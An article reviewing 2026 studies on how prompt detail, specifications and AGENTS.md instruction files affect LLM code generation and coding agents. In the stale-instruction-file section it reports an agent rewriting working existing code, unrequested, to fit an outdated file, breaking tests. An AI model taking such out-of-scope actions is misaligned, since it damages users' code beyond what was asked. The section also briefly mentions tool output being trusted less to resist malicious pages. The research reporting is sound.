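The gains on ParEval are hard to interpret. The full descriptions come from the correct solution, and the researchers rewrote them until this same model could solve the problems, so a high score with them is partly a result of that process. The descriptions also state both what the program must do and how to do it. One 25-word summary for a running-total problem tells the model to divide the input into chunks, compute local sums and then adjust them, and a user who can write that has already done much of the programming. The experiment shows that these models can turn a good plan into parallel code, but not how much they would gain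 from a clearer statement of the requirements alone.

### Which details matter

To find out which details help, Zi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 label the kinds of information in each summary. Almost every summary stated the goal, however short it was. Longer summaries more often described the function's core behaviour, inputs and outputs, edge cases and implementation steps. Scores also rose with length, so these details are plausible causes of the improvement. But the researchers didn't remove one kind of detail at a time, so it's possible that only one or two of them mattered.

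Midolo, Tufano and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation*, started with prompts that had failed instead. They had four models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, attempt each of 1,678 Python tasks ten times. In 2,369 cases a model failed all ten times. The researchers then showed the model the test error messages and let it try again up to five times. If it found a working program, they asked it to rewrite the original prompt to lead to such a program, and tested the new prompt ten times.

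This repaired 690 of the prompts, or 29%, counting one success in ten tries as a repair. The models couldn't repair the other 71%, even with the test results. The researchers compared 627 repaired prompts with the originals and sorted the changes into ten kinds, leaving out changes that gave away the code or relied on details found only in the tests.

| What the repaired prompt added or changed | Share of repaired prompts |
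|---|---|
| Details of the algorithm, such as definitions and formulas | 57% |
| Format of inputs and outputs | 44% |
| More examples | 24% |
| Conditions the result must meet | 23% |
| Libraries to use, and what for | 19% |
| Errors to raise, and when | 12% |
| Firmer language, such as "must" for "should" | 9% |
| Conditions the input must meet | 7% |
| Consistent names for variables | 3% |
| Both branches of a condition spelled out | 1% |

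Nearly all of these repairs add content. One task was to write a function that converts a decimal number to binary, and the original prompt didn't mention negative numbers. The repaired prompt specifies that they get a minus sign. Another repaired prompt defines the Jacobsthal numbers, a sequence that the original only named.

The table counts how often each change appeared, not how much it helped, and most repaired prompts contain several changes. The models could see a working program when they wrote the new prompts, which probably explains why details of the algorithm rank first. Some repairs also look like the `get_annotation` problem in SWE-bench. For example, one prompt for a plotting function had to specify the exact axis label "Frequency Spectrum Magnitude". A user might be happy with any sensible label, but the tests apparently required that one.

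Midolo and colleagues also surveyed 50 practitioners, and 88% rated specifying the input and output format as useful. Many rated extra examples as useful, but fewer than half said they add them to at least a quarter of their prompts.

### Making good prompts worse

Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, damaged the prompts of two benchmarks by having GPT-5 mini write up to three versions of each. One version deletes a single requirement, so that an instruction to insert a number between every two neighbours in a list becomes one to insert it into the list. Another uses vaguer words and names, such as "arrange" for "sort" and `place_between` for the function `intersperse`. The third adds typing errors and broken formatting. Eight open models, including Code Llama and Qwen2.5-Coder, then answered the original and damaged prompts, as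 did GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

The table shows the average change in pass@1, in percentage points.

| Damage to the prompt | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One requirement deleted | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Vaguer words and names | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| Typing errors and broken formatting | −1.5 | −0.4 |

On HumanEval, stronger models were not much more robust to damaged prompts. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 both lost 9.7 points when a requirement was removed. On LiveCodeBench, damaging the prompts hardly changed the average score.

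Akli and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. A HumanEval prompt states most things once, in a couple of sentences. A contest problem on LiveCodeBench has a description, a list of limits, an input and output format, and worked samples, so a fact missing from one part can often be recovered from another. In one problem, the task is to find the smallest possible sum of n distinct positive integers in which no two add up to k. Without the words "distinct positive", five ones would be a valid answer for n = 5 and k = 4, with a sum of 5. But the sample answer for that case is 18, so a careful reader can still work out the missing rule.

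The deleted sentences may also have mattered less on LiveCodeBench. Many of the constraints in a contest problem are numerical limits, such as a maximum road length of 10⁹, which help a programmer choose a fast enough algorithm but rarely change the correct answer.

The near-zero average also obscures a drop for the strongest model, GPT-5 mini. After one deletion in each of the 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, its score fell from 52.5% to 48.5%. It solved 65 problems that it had failed before and failed 105 that it had solved, a split that is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.003 on McNemar's test).

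### How a vaguer prompt can produce better code

Across the ten models, the vaguer wording fixed an average of 41 LiveCodeBench programs and broke 43. On HumanEval it fixed 8 and broke 20. Akli and colleagues read the pairs of programs for changes that could explain how a worse prompt led to a better program.

In one problem, the program must find the length of the shortest route that visits every city in a road network without loops. The best route uses every road twice, except the roads on the longest path between two cities, which it uses once. In the sample, the roads add up to 9 and the longest path is 7, so the answer is 18 − 7 = 11. With the original prompt, the model subtracted the longest single road, 4, and got 14. When the researchers deleted the line that limited road lengths to 10⁹, the model measured the longest path and solved the problem. They think that the limit, together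 with a note about overflow, led the model to use a memorised shortcut that only works when all roads meet in one city.

In another problem, the goal is to exchange money from one country's currency to the next and end up with as much of the last currency as possible. The model worked backwards from the last country, so money gained early in the chain never reached the end. When "currency" was reworded as "resource", the model worked forwards and got the right answer. The researchers attribute both errors to a word or number in the prompt that resembled something in the training data and led the model to copy the wrong solution.

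They also sorted the 54 problems that Claude Sonnet 4 solved only after a deletion. In 21 cases the first program used the right algorithm and failed only because it read its input in the wrong format. In 19 the constraint seemed to have led the model to a wrong algorithm, and in 9 to a complicated optimisation with a bug in it.

These explanations are plausible, but many of the gains may be chance. Any change to a prompt can make a borderline task pass or fail, and the vaguer wording changed the result on about 8% of the LiveCodeBench problems. On WatchPoint, the web programming benchmark, results changed even more often between two runs of the same prompt. Akli and colleagues expected identical output at temperature zero, so they didn't rerun the original prompts to measure this variation.

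They argue that the gains were not due to chance because some problems improved in several models. The vaguer wording fixed 69 problems for at least two models, and the deletions fixed 27. But a rough calculation suggests that chance would produce similar numbers. If each model's gains had fallen at random among the 1,055 problems, independently of the other models, about 58 problems would have improved in two or more models after the rewording, and about 31 after the deletions. The true figures for chance are probably higher, because similar models tend to be borderline on the same tasks.

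A misleading detail can apparently hurt a prompt, but the experiment, which the researchers call exploratory, is weak evidence that vagueness helps in general. Users also can't know in advance which true sentence will mislead the model, so they have no practical way to benefit from leaving one out.

### Requests that leave out the edge cases

Everyday requests are usually shorter than contest problems and repeat less of their information. For *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) wrote short tickets for small Python functions and kept a list of rules for each, some of which the ticket didn't mention. On eight of these tasks, 38% of first attempts by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 were correct, compared with 54% for the stronger Opus 4.8. On eight other tasks, where the algorithm was the hard part and the behaviour was fully specified,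 the researchers found no bugs in 45 valid answers.

One of their tasks, `split_money`, is nearly the same as the restaurant bill problem. One model's program handled the cents correctly but returned an empty list when there was nobody to pay, where the rules require an error. The ticket didn't specify what to do in that case, so an empty list was a defensible result, though not the one the researchers chose.

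In the main experiment, a second model received the missing rules and wrote tests for the program. The first model then received the failed tests as execution feedback. Thirty of the first programs for the eight tasks had bugs.

| What the test writer received | Bugs caught |
|---|---|
| The ticket | 0 of 30 |
| The ticket and an instruction to plan the tests first | 2 of 30 |
| The ticket and an instruction to test invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 of 30 |
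| The ticket and the rules as a paragraph | 27 of 30 |
| The ticket and the rules as a list, with one test for each | 30 of 30 |

This experiment separates content from technique unusually well. Planning added almost nothing without the rules, and the rules helped a great deal even as plain prose. Tests written with a general reminder about edge cases caught more than half of the bugs. But the test writer had to guess what the program should do in those cases, and on another set of tasks its tests rejected correct programs 33% of the time. The experiment doesn't directly show the effect of putting the rules in the original request, because the model that wrote the code never saw them there.

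### A specification in front of every task

In *Specification Before Generation*, Dhuri (2026) put the rules in the request. Dhuri wrote 50 programming tasks of the kind that banks, insurers and healthcare companies need for their servers, covering money, dates and times, access control, and requests that may arrive twice. Five models answered each task once as written and once preceded by the same 267-word text, which Dhuri calls the Specification Frame. The models had no tools and gave a single response each time.

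The frame has a few sentences of scene-setting, including the persona of a senior engineer at a regulated company. Most of the rest is rules. Amounts of money must be decimal numbers or whole cents, because ordinary floating-point numbers can't represent most decimal fractions exactly. Times must carry a time zone. A program that takes payments must check a key that identifies each request, so that a repeated request doesn't charge the customer twice. Other rules cover passwords, database queries, file paths and web redirects. The frame contains nothing specific to any one task, and the task descriptions don't include the rules. For example, a task might be to calculate a refund, with no instructions on how to store the amount.

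Dhuri pre-registered the study and set a one-shot rule. Dhuri would keep the first answer to each request and repeat a request only if it ended in an error or an empty response. Without such a rule, a researcher can bias a comparison of prompts, even unintentionally, by rerunning prompts that gave disappointing answers. Every program in the data is therefore a first attempt, but Dhuri did not test whether the programs worked.

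Nine automatic checkers searched the code for specific defects, such as money stored as floating-point numbers or times without a time zone. Each task had a fixed set of relevant checkers, and each checker could report at most one defect per program.

| Model | Defects, task only | Defects, with frame | Fewer defects per task | Differing pairs won by the frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 | 9 | 0.70 | 24 of 26 |
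| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 6 | 0.68 | 21 of 22 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 30 | 2 | 0.56 | 24 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22 | 2 | 0.40 | 17 of 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 4 | 0.16 | 9 of 10 |
| Total | 148 | 23 | 0.50 | 95 of 100 |

In 150 of the 250 pairs, both programs had the same number of defects. In 95 of the other 100, the program written with the frame had fewer. The difference was significant for every model after Holm's correction. Defects in handling money accounted for the largest share of the improvement, falling from 66 to 8, and defects in handling repeated requests fell from 32 to 2.

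Dhuri notes that the frame helped most where a model did worst without it. Much of this pattern arises because a model with few defects has few to remove, and GPT-5.6 Sol had only 12 without the frame. The share of defects removed varies less, from 67% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 93% for Qwen.

The most serious limitation is that the same person wrote the tasks, the frame, the checkers and a book that recommends the frame. The checkers look for what the frame asks for, much like the checklists in Sharma's NestJS study. Dhuri replies that this is the claim under test, that stating a rule makes a model follow it. That is fair, but it is a narrower result than "the code got better". To get an independent measurement, Dhuri also ran Bandit, a widely used security scanner whose makers knew nothing of the frame. It reported 53 issues of medium or high severity in code written without the frame and 11 in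 code written with it, and the count was lower with the frame for all five models.

Neither measurement shows whether a program works correctly. A refund function could use decimal numbers, pass every checker and still refund the wrong amount. Dhuri cites other research in which prompts and methods that made code more secure also broke some of it, and acknowledges that this study can't rule out the same trade-off.

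Sixteen of the 500 programs were also cut off partway, apparently in transmission, and 14 of those were generated with the frame. Most of the checkers couldn't read these files and so reported no problems in them, which counted in the frame's favour. When Dhuri removed every affected pair, results were still clearly better with the frame for each model. Of the complete programs, all 236 generated with the frame compiled, as did 247 of the 248 without it.

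### Would thinking first have done as well?

The 267 words of rules might improve a model's code by making it reason longer about the task, rather than by what they specify. Testing this would require two control prompts, one with neutral text of the same length and one with an instruction to reason before writing the code. Dhuri ran neither but plans to include both in a follow-up study, along with tests of whether the programs work.

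Garg tested the second kind of control in a study described in InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* (2026). Two strong coding assistants wrote simple functions of ten kinds. The results were correct 59% of the time when the prompt asked only for code, 92% when it asked the model to write a specification first, and 95% when it asked the model to reason about edge cases first without writing a specification. So on easy tasks, most of the apparent benefit of specifying first came from thinking about the problem.

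This gain from reasoning is larger than the earlier chain-of-thought experiments would suggest. One likely reason is that Garg's instruction pointed the model to edge cases, which is more specific than "think step by step". Garg describes the findings as preliminary.

The control also applies less directly to Dhuri's frame. In Garg's experiment the model wrote the specification itself, so the procedure was only a technique and added no new facts about the task. Dhuri's frame states decisions that a model could otherwise make either way. More thought might lead a model to avoid storing money as floating-point numbers, but is less likely to lead five different models to require a key for repeated requests. Some of the models may also have been reasoning at length already. Dhuri had to raise the output limit for Claude Sonnet 5 because its reasoning used up the space for the answer.

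Dhuri also cites two tasks whose text explicitly mentions time zones as evidence that the frame works through its content rather than by prompting more thought. No model made any of the mistakes checked for on either task, with or without the frame. That fits the idea that stating a requirement prevents the defect, but it can't settle how the frame works, because there were no mistakes for either its content or longer thinking to prevent.

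Garg's harder task was a banking service with 20 rules. A weak model scored 23.8% both when it wrote only code and when it wrote a specification and the code in one response. It scored 45% when it wrote the specification first and implemented it in a separate request, but that comparison rests on four runs (p ≈ 0.18), and the separate request also gave the model a second pass at the problem. Specifying first raised a strong model's score by only about 2 points, because that model already met nearly all of the rules.

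## Coding agents in real repositories

A coding agent can explore the project to find some of the information a request leaves out, whereas a model that writes a single function has only the prompt. Programmers give the agent two kinds of text, the request and the project's instruction file, and researchers have measured how both affect the resolution rate.

### What people leave out of their requests

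SWE-bench tasks come from issue reports, which are written for strangers. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) compared such reports with what developers type to an agent. They took the first request of each session in SWE-chat, a public collection of recorded work with coding agents, and kept the 1,589 that asked for new code or a bug fix. They then discarded 871, mostly because a model or a tool had written the text attributed to the user, which left 718.

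They then sorted the information in each request into fields based on GitHub's standard issue forms. Suppose `split_bill` has a bug. "It loses a cent when three people share ten dollars" is a problem statement, and "the first person should pay the extra cent" is the desired behaviour. The call `split_bill(1000, 3)` is a reproduction step, and the Python version is environment information. In a feature request, the problem statement names the feature, and the user may add a motivation. Anything else, such as a link or a date, counts as additional information.

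| Share that included | Real requests | Benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| *Bug fixes* | | |
| Desired behaviour | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Steps to reproduce | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Environment information | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Additional information | 26.9% | 47.8% |
| *New features* | | |
| Motivation | 8.9% | 96.1% |
| Additional information | 29.6% | 53.4% |

Of the real requests, 88% contained only a problem statement and perhaps some additional information, compared with 7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. The real requests were also mostly casual in tone (87%), while the benchmark tasks were mostly formal (94%).

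Real requests are not always short, though. They averaged 1,427 characters, compared with 1,672 to 2,776 in four agent benchmarks. Problem statements can include pasted error messages, which probably account for some of that length.

### The same tasks with less information

To measure the effect of the missing information, Kim and colleagues needed a full and a sparse version of each task. They had GPT-5.4 assign each sentence of a benchmark description to a field without changing the words, then rewrite the result in the casual style of real requests, keeping code and error messages intact. The method needs descriptions that contain every field, so only 381 of 1,229 tasks remained, 192 bug fixes and 189 new features. These were harder than the excluded tasks. With the original descriptions, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 53.9% of them, compared with 63.0% of the excluded tasks.

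One of the sparse requests, for the documentation tool Sphinx, reads "Fix the glossary duplicate-term error caused by different casing" and includes the text of the warning. It doesn't specify whether two terms that differ only in capitalization should be separate entries or one. An agent can find the code that issues the warning, but it may not be able to tell from that code which the user wants.

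Seven models attempted the full and sparse versions three times each, all in the same simple agent program. Every model solved fewer tasks from the sparse requests. The average loss was 6.4 points, ranging from 4.0 for MiniMax M3 to 8.0 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the models' ranking changed slightly. A loss in all seven models, each averaged over three runs, is unlikely to be due to chance. The average loss was 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on new features.

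On the sparse requests, six of the seven models took more steps and cost more, by 6.2% on average, but this extra exploration didn't make up for the missing information.

### Which details were worth stating

Kim and colleagues then tested four of the seven models, removing the fields one at a time. The table gives the four models' average resolution rate.

| Content of the request | Resolution rate |
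|---|---|
| *Bug fixes* | |
| Original description | 56.2% |
| All five fields, in casual style | 56.2% |
| Additional information removed | 54.5% |
| Environment information also removed | 55.2% |
| Steps to reproduce also removed | 54.4% |
| Desired behaviour also removed, leaving the problem statement | 46.4% |
| *New features* | |
| Original description | 44.2% |
| All three fields, in casual style | 42.4% |
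| Additional information removed | 43.0% |
| Motivation also removed, leaving the problem statement | 39.6% |

Stating the desired behaviour of a bug fix added 8.0 points, and the effect was significant for all four models. The other three fields together added 1.8 points. Giving a motivation for a new feature added 3.4 points on average, but most of that came from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which gained 7.1 points. The other three models gained between 1.8 and 2.8 points, and these gains were not significant. Changing the style while keeping the information had no significant effect on any model.

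These differences make sense for an agent that can investigate. It can look up the Python version with one command and can often reproduce a bug by itself. But a description of what the program does wrong may leave several possibilities for what it should do instead. A feature request has less of this problem because it usually describes the wanted behaviour.

The researchers removed the steps to reproduce but left the desired behaviour in the request, so the table shows only that the steps add little when a request already states what should happen. They might help more in a request without that statement.

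The 8 points may also overstate what an ordinary user would gain. For tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, Kim and colleagues merged the issue text with a list of requirements describing the behaviour that the hidden tests check. In a bug fix, most of that list presumably counted as desired behaviour. A user who adds "the first person should pay the extra cent" describes the desired behaviour much less completely.

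On the other hand, the tasks are public, so some models may have seen the fixes in training, which would make the loss from sparse requests look too small. The experiment also left out the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which might infer the desired behaviour from the surrounding code more often than the seven tested.

In *Saving SWE-Bench*, Spandan Garg, Benjamin Steenhoek and Yufan Huang had already rewritten repository tasks to resemble developers' messages. According to Kim and colleagues, that study changed several properties of each description at once, so it is hard to tell whether a lower score came from missing information or from how the request was written. RealSWE separates the two, and nearly all of the measurable loss came from missing information.

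### Instruction files and the resolution rate

Over 60,000 public repositories now contain an AGENTS.md or a similar file. These files typically describe the project's layout, build and test commands, and coding conventions. Many agents have a command that writes one.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether instruction files help agents solve tasks. No repository in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task selection from SWE-bench, has an instruction file written by its own developers, so the researchers also built CTXBench, a benchmark of 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects that have one. They tested Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, and Qwen Code with a Qwen model. Each agent worked without a file, with a file generated by its own command and, on CTXBench, with the developers' file.

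| Compared with no file | Change in resolution rate | p-value | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated file, SWE-bench Lite | −0.5 points | 0.87 | +20% |
| Generated file, CTXBench | −2 points | 0.37 | +23% |
| Developers' file, CTXBench | +2.4 points | 0.21 | up to +19% |

None of the changes in the resolution rate is statistically significant. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038), but that doesn't show that either kind is better than no file.

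The experiment can't rule out a modest benefit. Each agent tried each task once per condition, and agents' scores can differ by several points between identical runs. The 2.4-point gain (p = 0.21) implies a 95% interval of very roughly −1 to +6 points. For a team whose agents handle hundreds of tasks, a true gain of 5 points could justify the extra cost.

The first version of *Evaluating AGENTS.md* reported in its abstract that the files "tend to reduce task success rates", and InfoQ's *New Research Reassesses the Value of AGENTS.md Files for AI Coding* gave the effects as −3% for generated files and +4% for human-written ones. The current version concludes only that the files don't generally improve success. Some advice, such as Osmani's *Stop Using /init for AGENTS.md* (2026), dates from the earlier version.

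Khatri compared three conditions on real tasks from three Python projects. The agent had either no instruction file, the full file in every prompt, or a set of topic files to look up when needed. For two of the projects, the topic files contained at least ten times as much text as the original file. The comparison produced 288 runs with valid results.

| | Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.5) |
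|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Full file in every prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Topic files to look up | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The differences are small, inconsistent between the agents and not statistically significant. In Khatri's simulation, experiments of this size usually missed even a fairly large effect, so this result is mainly useful as support for the larger study.

### Shorter runs

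*Evaluating AGENTS.md* found that instruction files made agents more expensive, but Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* that the files made an agent faster. They had Codex redo 124 small pull requests from 10 repositories, with and without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median running time fell 29%, from 99 to 70 seconds, and the median number of tokens the model wrote fell 17%.

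Lulla and colleagues didn't measure whether the code was correct. They compared 50 of the results with the human-written changes, but only to confirm that the agent had made a serious attempt. A faster run is an advantage only if the result is equally good, which this experiment can't show.

The two findings on cost also conflict less than they seem to. In Lulla and colleagues' experiment, the median total token count, including everything the model read, was 1.3% higher with the file. The mean was 10% lower because the file shortened some very long runs. The tasks also differed, since each pull request in their experiment changed at most 100 lines in five files or fewer.

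Khatri's data suggest that an instruction file can save time by warning an agent about slow tests. The file for opshin, a compiler, includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, which an agent would otherwise discover by running it. Claude Code ran the whole suite 3.7 times per attempt without the file, 2.4 times with the file in the prompt, and 1.7 times with the topic files. The average attempt became about 24% shorter. Khatri found this only after looking through the results, and it rests on a handful of tasks from one project and one agent.

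### Rules picked at random

A much larger experiment seems to show that instruction files do raise success. In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 679 rule files from GitHub and ran Claude Code with Opus 4.6 more than 5,000 times on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The main comparison used 58 borderline tasks, which the agent solved 30% to 70% of the time without rules.

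| Rules in the file | Resolution rate |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Picked at random | 63.8% |
| Curated by the researchers | 63.8% |
| Popular | 60.3% |
| From the wrong domain | 58.6% |
| From the matching domain | 56.9% |
| In shuffled order | 56.9% |
| In the agent's native format only | 56.9% |

Random rules did as well as curated ones, and rules from the wrong domain did slightly better than rules from the right one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that any set of rules makes the model work more carefully. If so, the benefit comes from having some rules in the prompt, and their content and wording matter little.

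The evidence that rules help at all is weak, however. None of the seven sets was by itself significantly better than no rules. The researchers rely instead on the fact that all seven beat the baseline, which would happen by chance only 1 time in 128 if the seven comparisons were independent. They weren't, because all seven used the same baseline, a single run of each task. If the baseline runs were unlucky, all seven sets would look better than they are.

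The earlier baseline score was probably low by chance. In a second experiment on 58 tasks, Zhang and colleagues averaged three runs per task, and the agent without rules scored 60.3%. The seven sets of rules in the table average 59.6%, which is no gain over this more reliable baseline.

The paper's title refers to another finding, that prohibitions help and positive instructions hurt. The researchers removed rules one at a time from a set of 18 and ran the agent on 35 tasks. The three rules that stood out as helpful were all prohibitions. The strongest was "do not refactor unrelated code", and removing it lowered performance by 20 points (p = 0.016). The researchers acknowledge that this result wouldn't be significant after correcting for 18 comparisons.

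A second test of the same rules gave the opposite result for one of the three. When Zhang and colleagues tested each rule alone on 17 tasks the agent had solved before, the rule against installing new dependencies was among the most harmful. The agent failed four tasks with this rule, compared with about two expected in a rerun without rules. The 18 rules together didn't help either. With them, the agent scored 65.7% on the 35 tasks, compared with 68.6% to 74.3% in repeated measurements without rules.

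Telling an agent what it must not do may still be sensible, since a model can't guess a project's prohibitions, but these data don't show that prohibitions raise the resolution rate. *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026) found no benefit from publicly available rules either, with a pass rate of 0.498 compared with 0.502 without rules. Rules that the researchers' own program generated and refined made the code shorter and the runs cheaper but left the pass rate about the same.

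### Why an agent can follow a file and still fail

Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents mostly follow the instruction files, so ignored instructions are an unlikely explanation for these results. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when none did. With instruction files, agents also ran more tests and searched and read more files, and GPT-5.2 wrote 14% to 22% more reasoning. This extra work explains the higher cost, and the results suggest that the additional testing and reading were mostly unnecessary for passing the hidden tests.

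Much of what the instruction files contain is also elsewhere in the repository. Nearly all the files that Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 generated included an overview of the project. A useful overview should help an agent find the right files sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues counted the steps before each agent first opened or edited a file that the human fix had changed, and the instruction files didn't meaningfully reduce the number. GPT-5.1 mini took longer with them because it searched for the instruction file and reread it, sometimes several times, although the text was already in its prompt.

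Osmani describes a test from the earlier version of the study that supports this explanation. When the researchers removed all other documentation from the repositories, generated files improved performance by 2.7%. The files gave agents useful information that they couldn't get elsewhere.

Khatri looked at attempts that failed only a few hidden tests, where one more fact should have been enough. In one task on opshin, the agent built an entire compiler optimisation but introduced a bug. In another, it failed to work out what a type check implied about the code after it. A general guide to the project would not have prevented either mistake.

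Khatri also reran two such tasks in all three conditions with both agents, for a total of 36 runs, to see whether the real instruction files could turn a near miss into a success, but they didn't. On the only task either agent solved, Claude Code succeeded in two of three attempts without a file, one of three with the full file, and none of three with the topic files.

Khatri concludes that the agents lacked skill, not knowledge of the repository. That fits the two opshin examples, but the task that Claude Code sometimes solved is more ambiguous. The task was to renew a login token before it expired, and the agent wrote code that renewed it after a request had failed. Khatri classes this as a poor choice of pattern, but an unclear request could equally be the cause. A user who wanted early renewal could have said so in a sentence. A general instruction file would rarely contain that sentence,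 because it concerns one task.

The two kinds of text may give such different results because they contain different information. In RealSWE, the useful information was what the user wanted from the change. The instruction files in these experiments mostly described the project, and an agent can learn much of that by reading the code.

### Conventions that tests don't check

Programmers also use instruction files to state project requirements that a resolution rate doesn't measure, such as a style of test, a format for commit messages, or a note about the use of AI. Code that ignores all of these can still pass every hidden test. In METR's study of patches from SWE-bench Verified, maintainers gave ignoring a project's conventions as one reason for rejecting code that worked.

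In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Truong, Goh and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents follow projects' rules for contributors. They extracted 823 mandatory rules from the contributor documentation of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified and wrote a small program to check each one. For example, Django requires contributors to use the `assertIs` function when a test checks for true or false. One agent passed all the tests on a Django task but used a different function.

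Four models working in two agent programs resolved more than 80% of the 500 tasks on average, but they broke 43.1% of the rules that applied to their work. The prompt told them where the documentation was and to consult it first, but they searched for the rules in only 28.9% of runs. When the researchers instead collected the rules in one local file and told the agents to read it, compliance rose by 8.75 points on average.

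This is better evidence for instruction files than any of the experiments on the resolution rate, although the gain is modest. Even with the rules in one file, the agents broke about a third of them. The estimate is also somewhat rough. Two experienced programmers accepted 87.2% of the 150 checking programs they reviewed, so some of the violations are probably errors in the checks. Half of the violations happened while the agent was working, for instance in how it ran the tests, and a maintainer who saw only the finished code might never notice them.

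A model can't learn rules like these from general knowledge, because different projects' rules conflict. Django requires an issue number in its commit messages, and the web framework Flask forbids one. Many companies also have rules and habits that appear in no public code. A developer quoted by InfoQ argues that the main use of such files is "domain knowledge that the model is not aware of", which is common in private projects and rare in the small public ones that Gloaguen and colleagues tested. If this is right, benchmarks built from public repositories will underestimate how useful the files are. No experiment described here has tested this on private code.

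Osmani uses the same argument to recommend leaving out anything the agent can discover by reading the code. One line worth keeping, for example, is a note that three live parts of the product still need a folder of old code that looks unused. An agent tidying up the project might delete the folder, and the tests might not catch the mistake.

The format of the file seems to matter less than its content. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) summarises experiments by McMillan that found limited differences between formats, lengths and placements. McMillan also found that agents followed the instructions less well as a session went on.

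### Outdated instruction files

Agents tend to follow instruction files, including wrong ones. Teams often neglect these files. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 441 company repositories in which developers had never changed 73.8% of such files after adding them.

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might specify `print` for status messages while every module used the logging library. They then asked Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol to add a feature to each project, without mentioning conventions in the request.

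The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices and the existing code in 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict between the two in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex mentioned it in only two of 80 runs, and in 20 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how the agent software presents the two sources. The instruction file reaches the model as a user instruction, while the code reaches it as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority so that a malicious web page or file can't take control of an agent. The model therefore still treats an outdated description of the code in the instruction file as a command.

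To test a remedy based on this explanation, they added a sentence to the user's personal instruction file, which applies to all projects. The sentence told the agent to follow the existing code wherever it disagreed with the documentation and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that matched the code rose to 91.4%, and Codex no longer rewrote working code. All 160 runs with the sentence passed every test, compared with 89.4% of the runs without it.

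A single well-chosen sentence thus changed the agents' choices more than whole instruction files changed the resolution rate in the other experiments. The projects suited that sentence, though, because in all of them the file was out of date and the code was right. If a team has just adopted a new convention and hasn't yet converted its old code, the same sentence would make agents continue the practice the team wants to abandon. Such a team could state in the project's file which parts of the code still need converting, since the agent has no other way to know.

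## Experiments in which people write the prompts

People who write detailed benchmark prompts, as in PartialOrderEval or Dhuri's study, already know what the program should do. Such studies measure how well a model uses information already in the prompt, not whether people would think to include it. Someone who has never thought of a restaurant bill with no diners won't write a rule for it, even in a long prompt.

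### No template, a short one and a long one

In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026), 72 people wrote Python programs with the free version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4o. All had recently studied requirements engineering, which is working out and writing down what software must do.

Each person worked on one of two programs. One had to suggest start times for a meeting, given the day's calendar, and the other had to decide whether limited resources could cover a set of requests. The task descriptions deliberately left out details. For example, a meeting had to respect "typical working hours", but the description didn't specify the hours.

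The researchers split the participants at random into three groups of 24, balanced for Python skill and experience with language models.

- **No template:** participants could start prompting at once.
- **Short template:** they first wrote down the goal, inputs, outputs, constraints, assumptions and acceptance criteria, which describe what should happen in a given situation.
- **Long template:** they also had to list invariants (properties that must hold every time the program runs), forbidden behaviour, edge cases, and rules for choosing between equally valid answers.

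Neither template contained facts about the tasks, so a template could help only by getting people to supply those facts themselves. Everyone then wrote at least five tests, confirmed that their program passed them, and estimated how it would do on the researchers' 33 hidden tests.

| | No template | Short template | Long template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests failed, out of 33 | 21.5 | 19.7 | 11.4 |
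| *Share of tests failed, by kind* | | | |
| Invariants | 93% | 85% | 31% |
| Constraints | 76% | 71% | 51% |
| Unsupported assumptions | 58% | 50% | 24% |
| Edge cases | 48% | 48% | 31% |
| Choice between valid answers | 8% | 0% | 0% |

The short template cut failures by 8.7% and the long one by 47.2%. Even so, only one of the 72 programs passed every test, and its author had used the long template.

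The paper's two statistical analyses give different levels of support for this result. A simple comparison of the three groups gives p < 0.001. An adjusted model gives p = 0.029 for the long template against no template, which rises to 0.205 after correction for multiple comparisons. The simple comparison is probably more reliable. Its figures imply that scores within a group typically varied by about five tests, so a gap of ten between groups of 24 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The adjusted model is designed for counts without an upper limit, but nobody could fail more than 33 tests.

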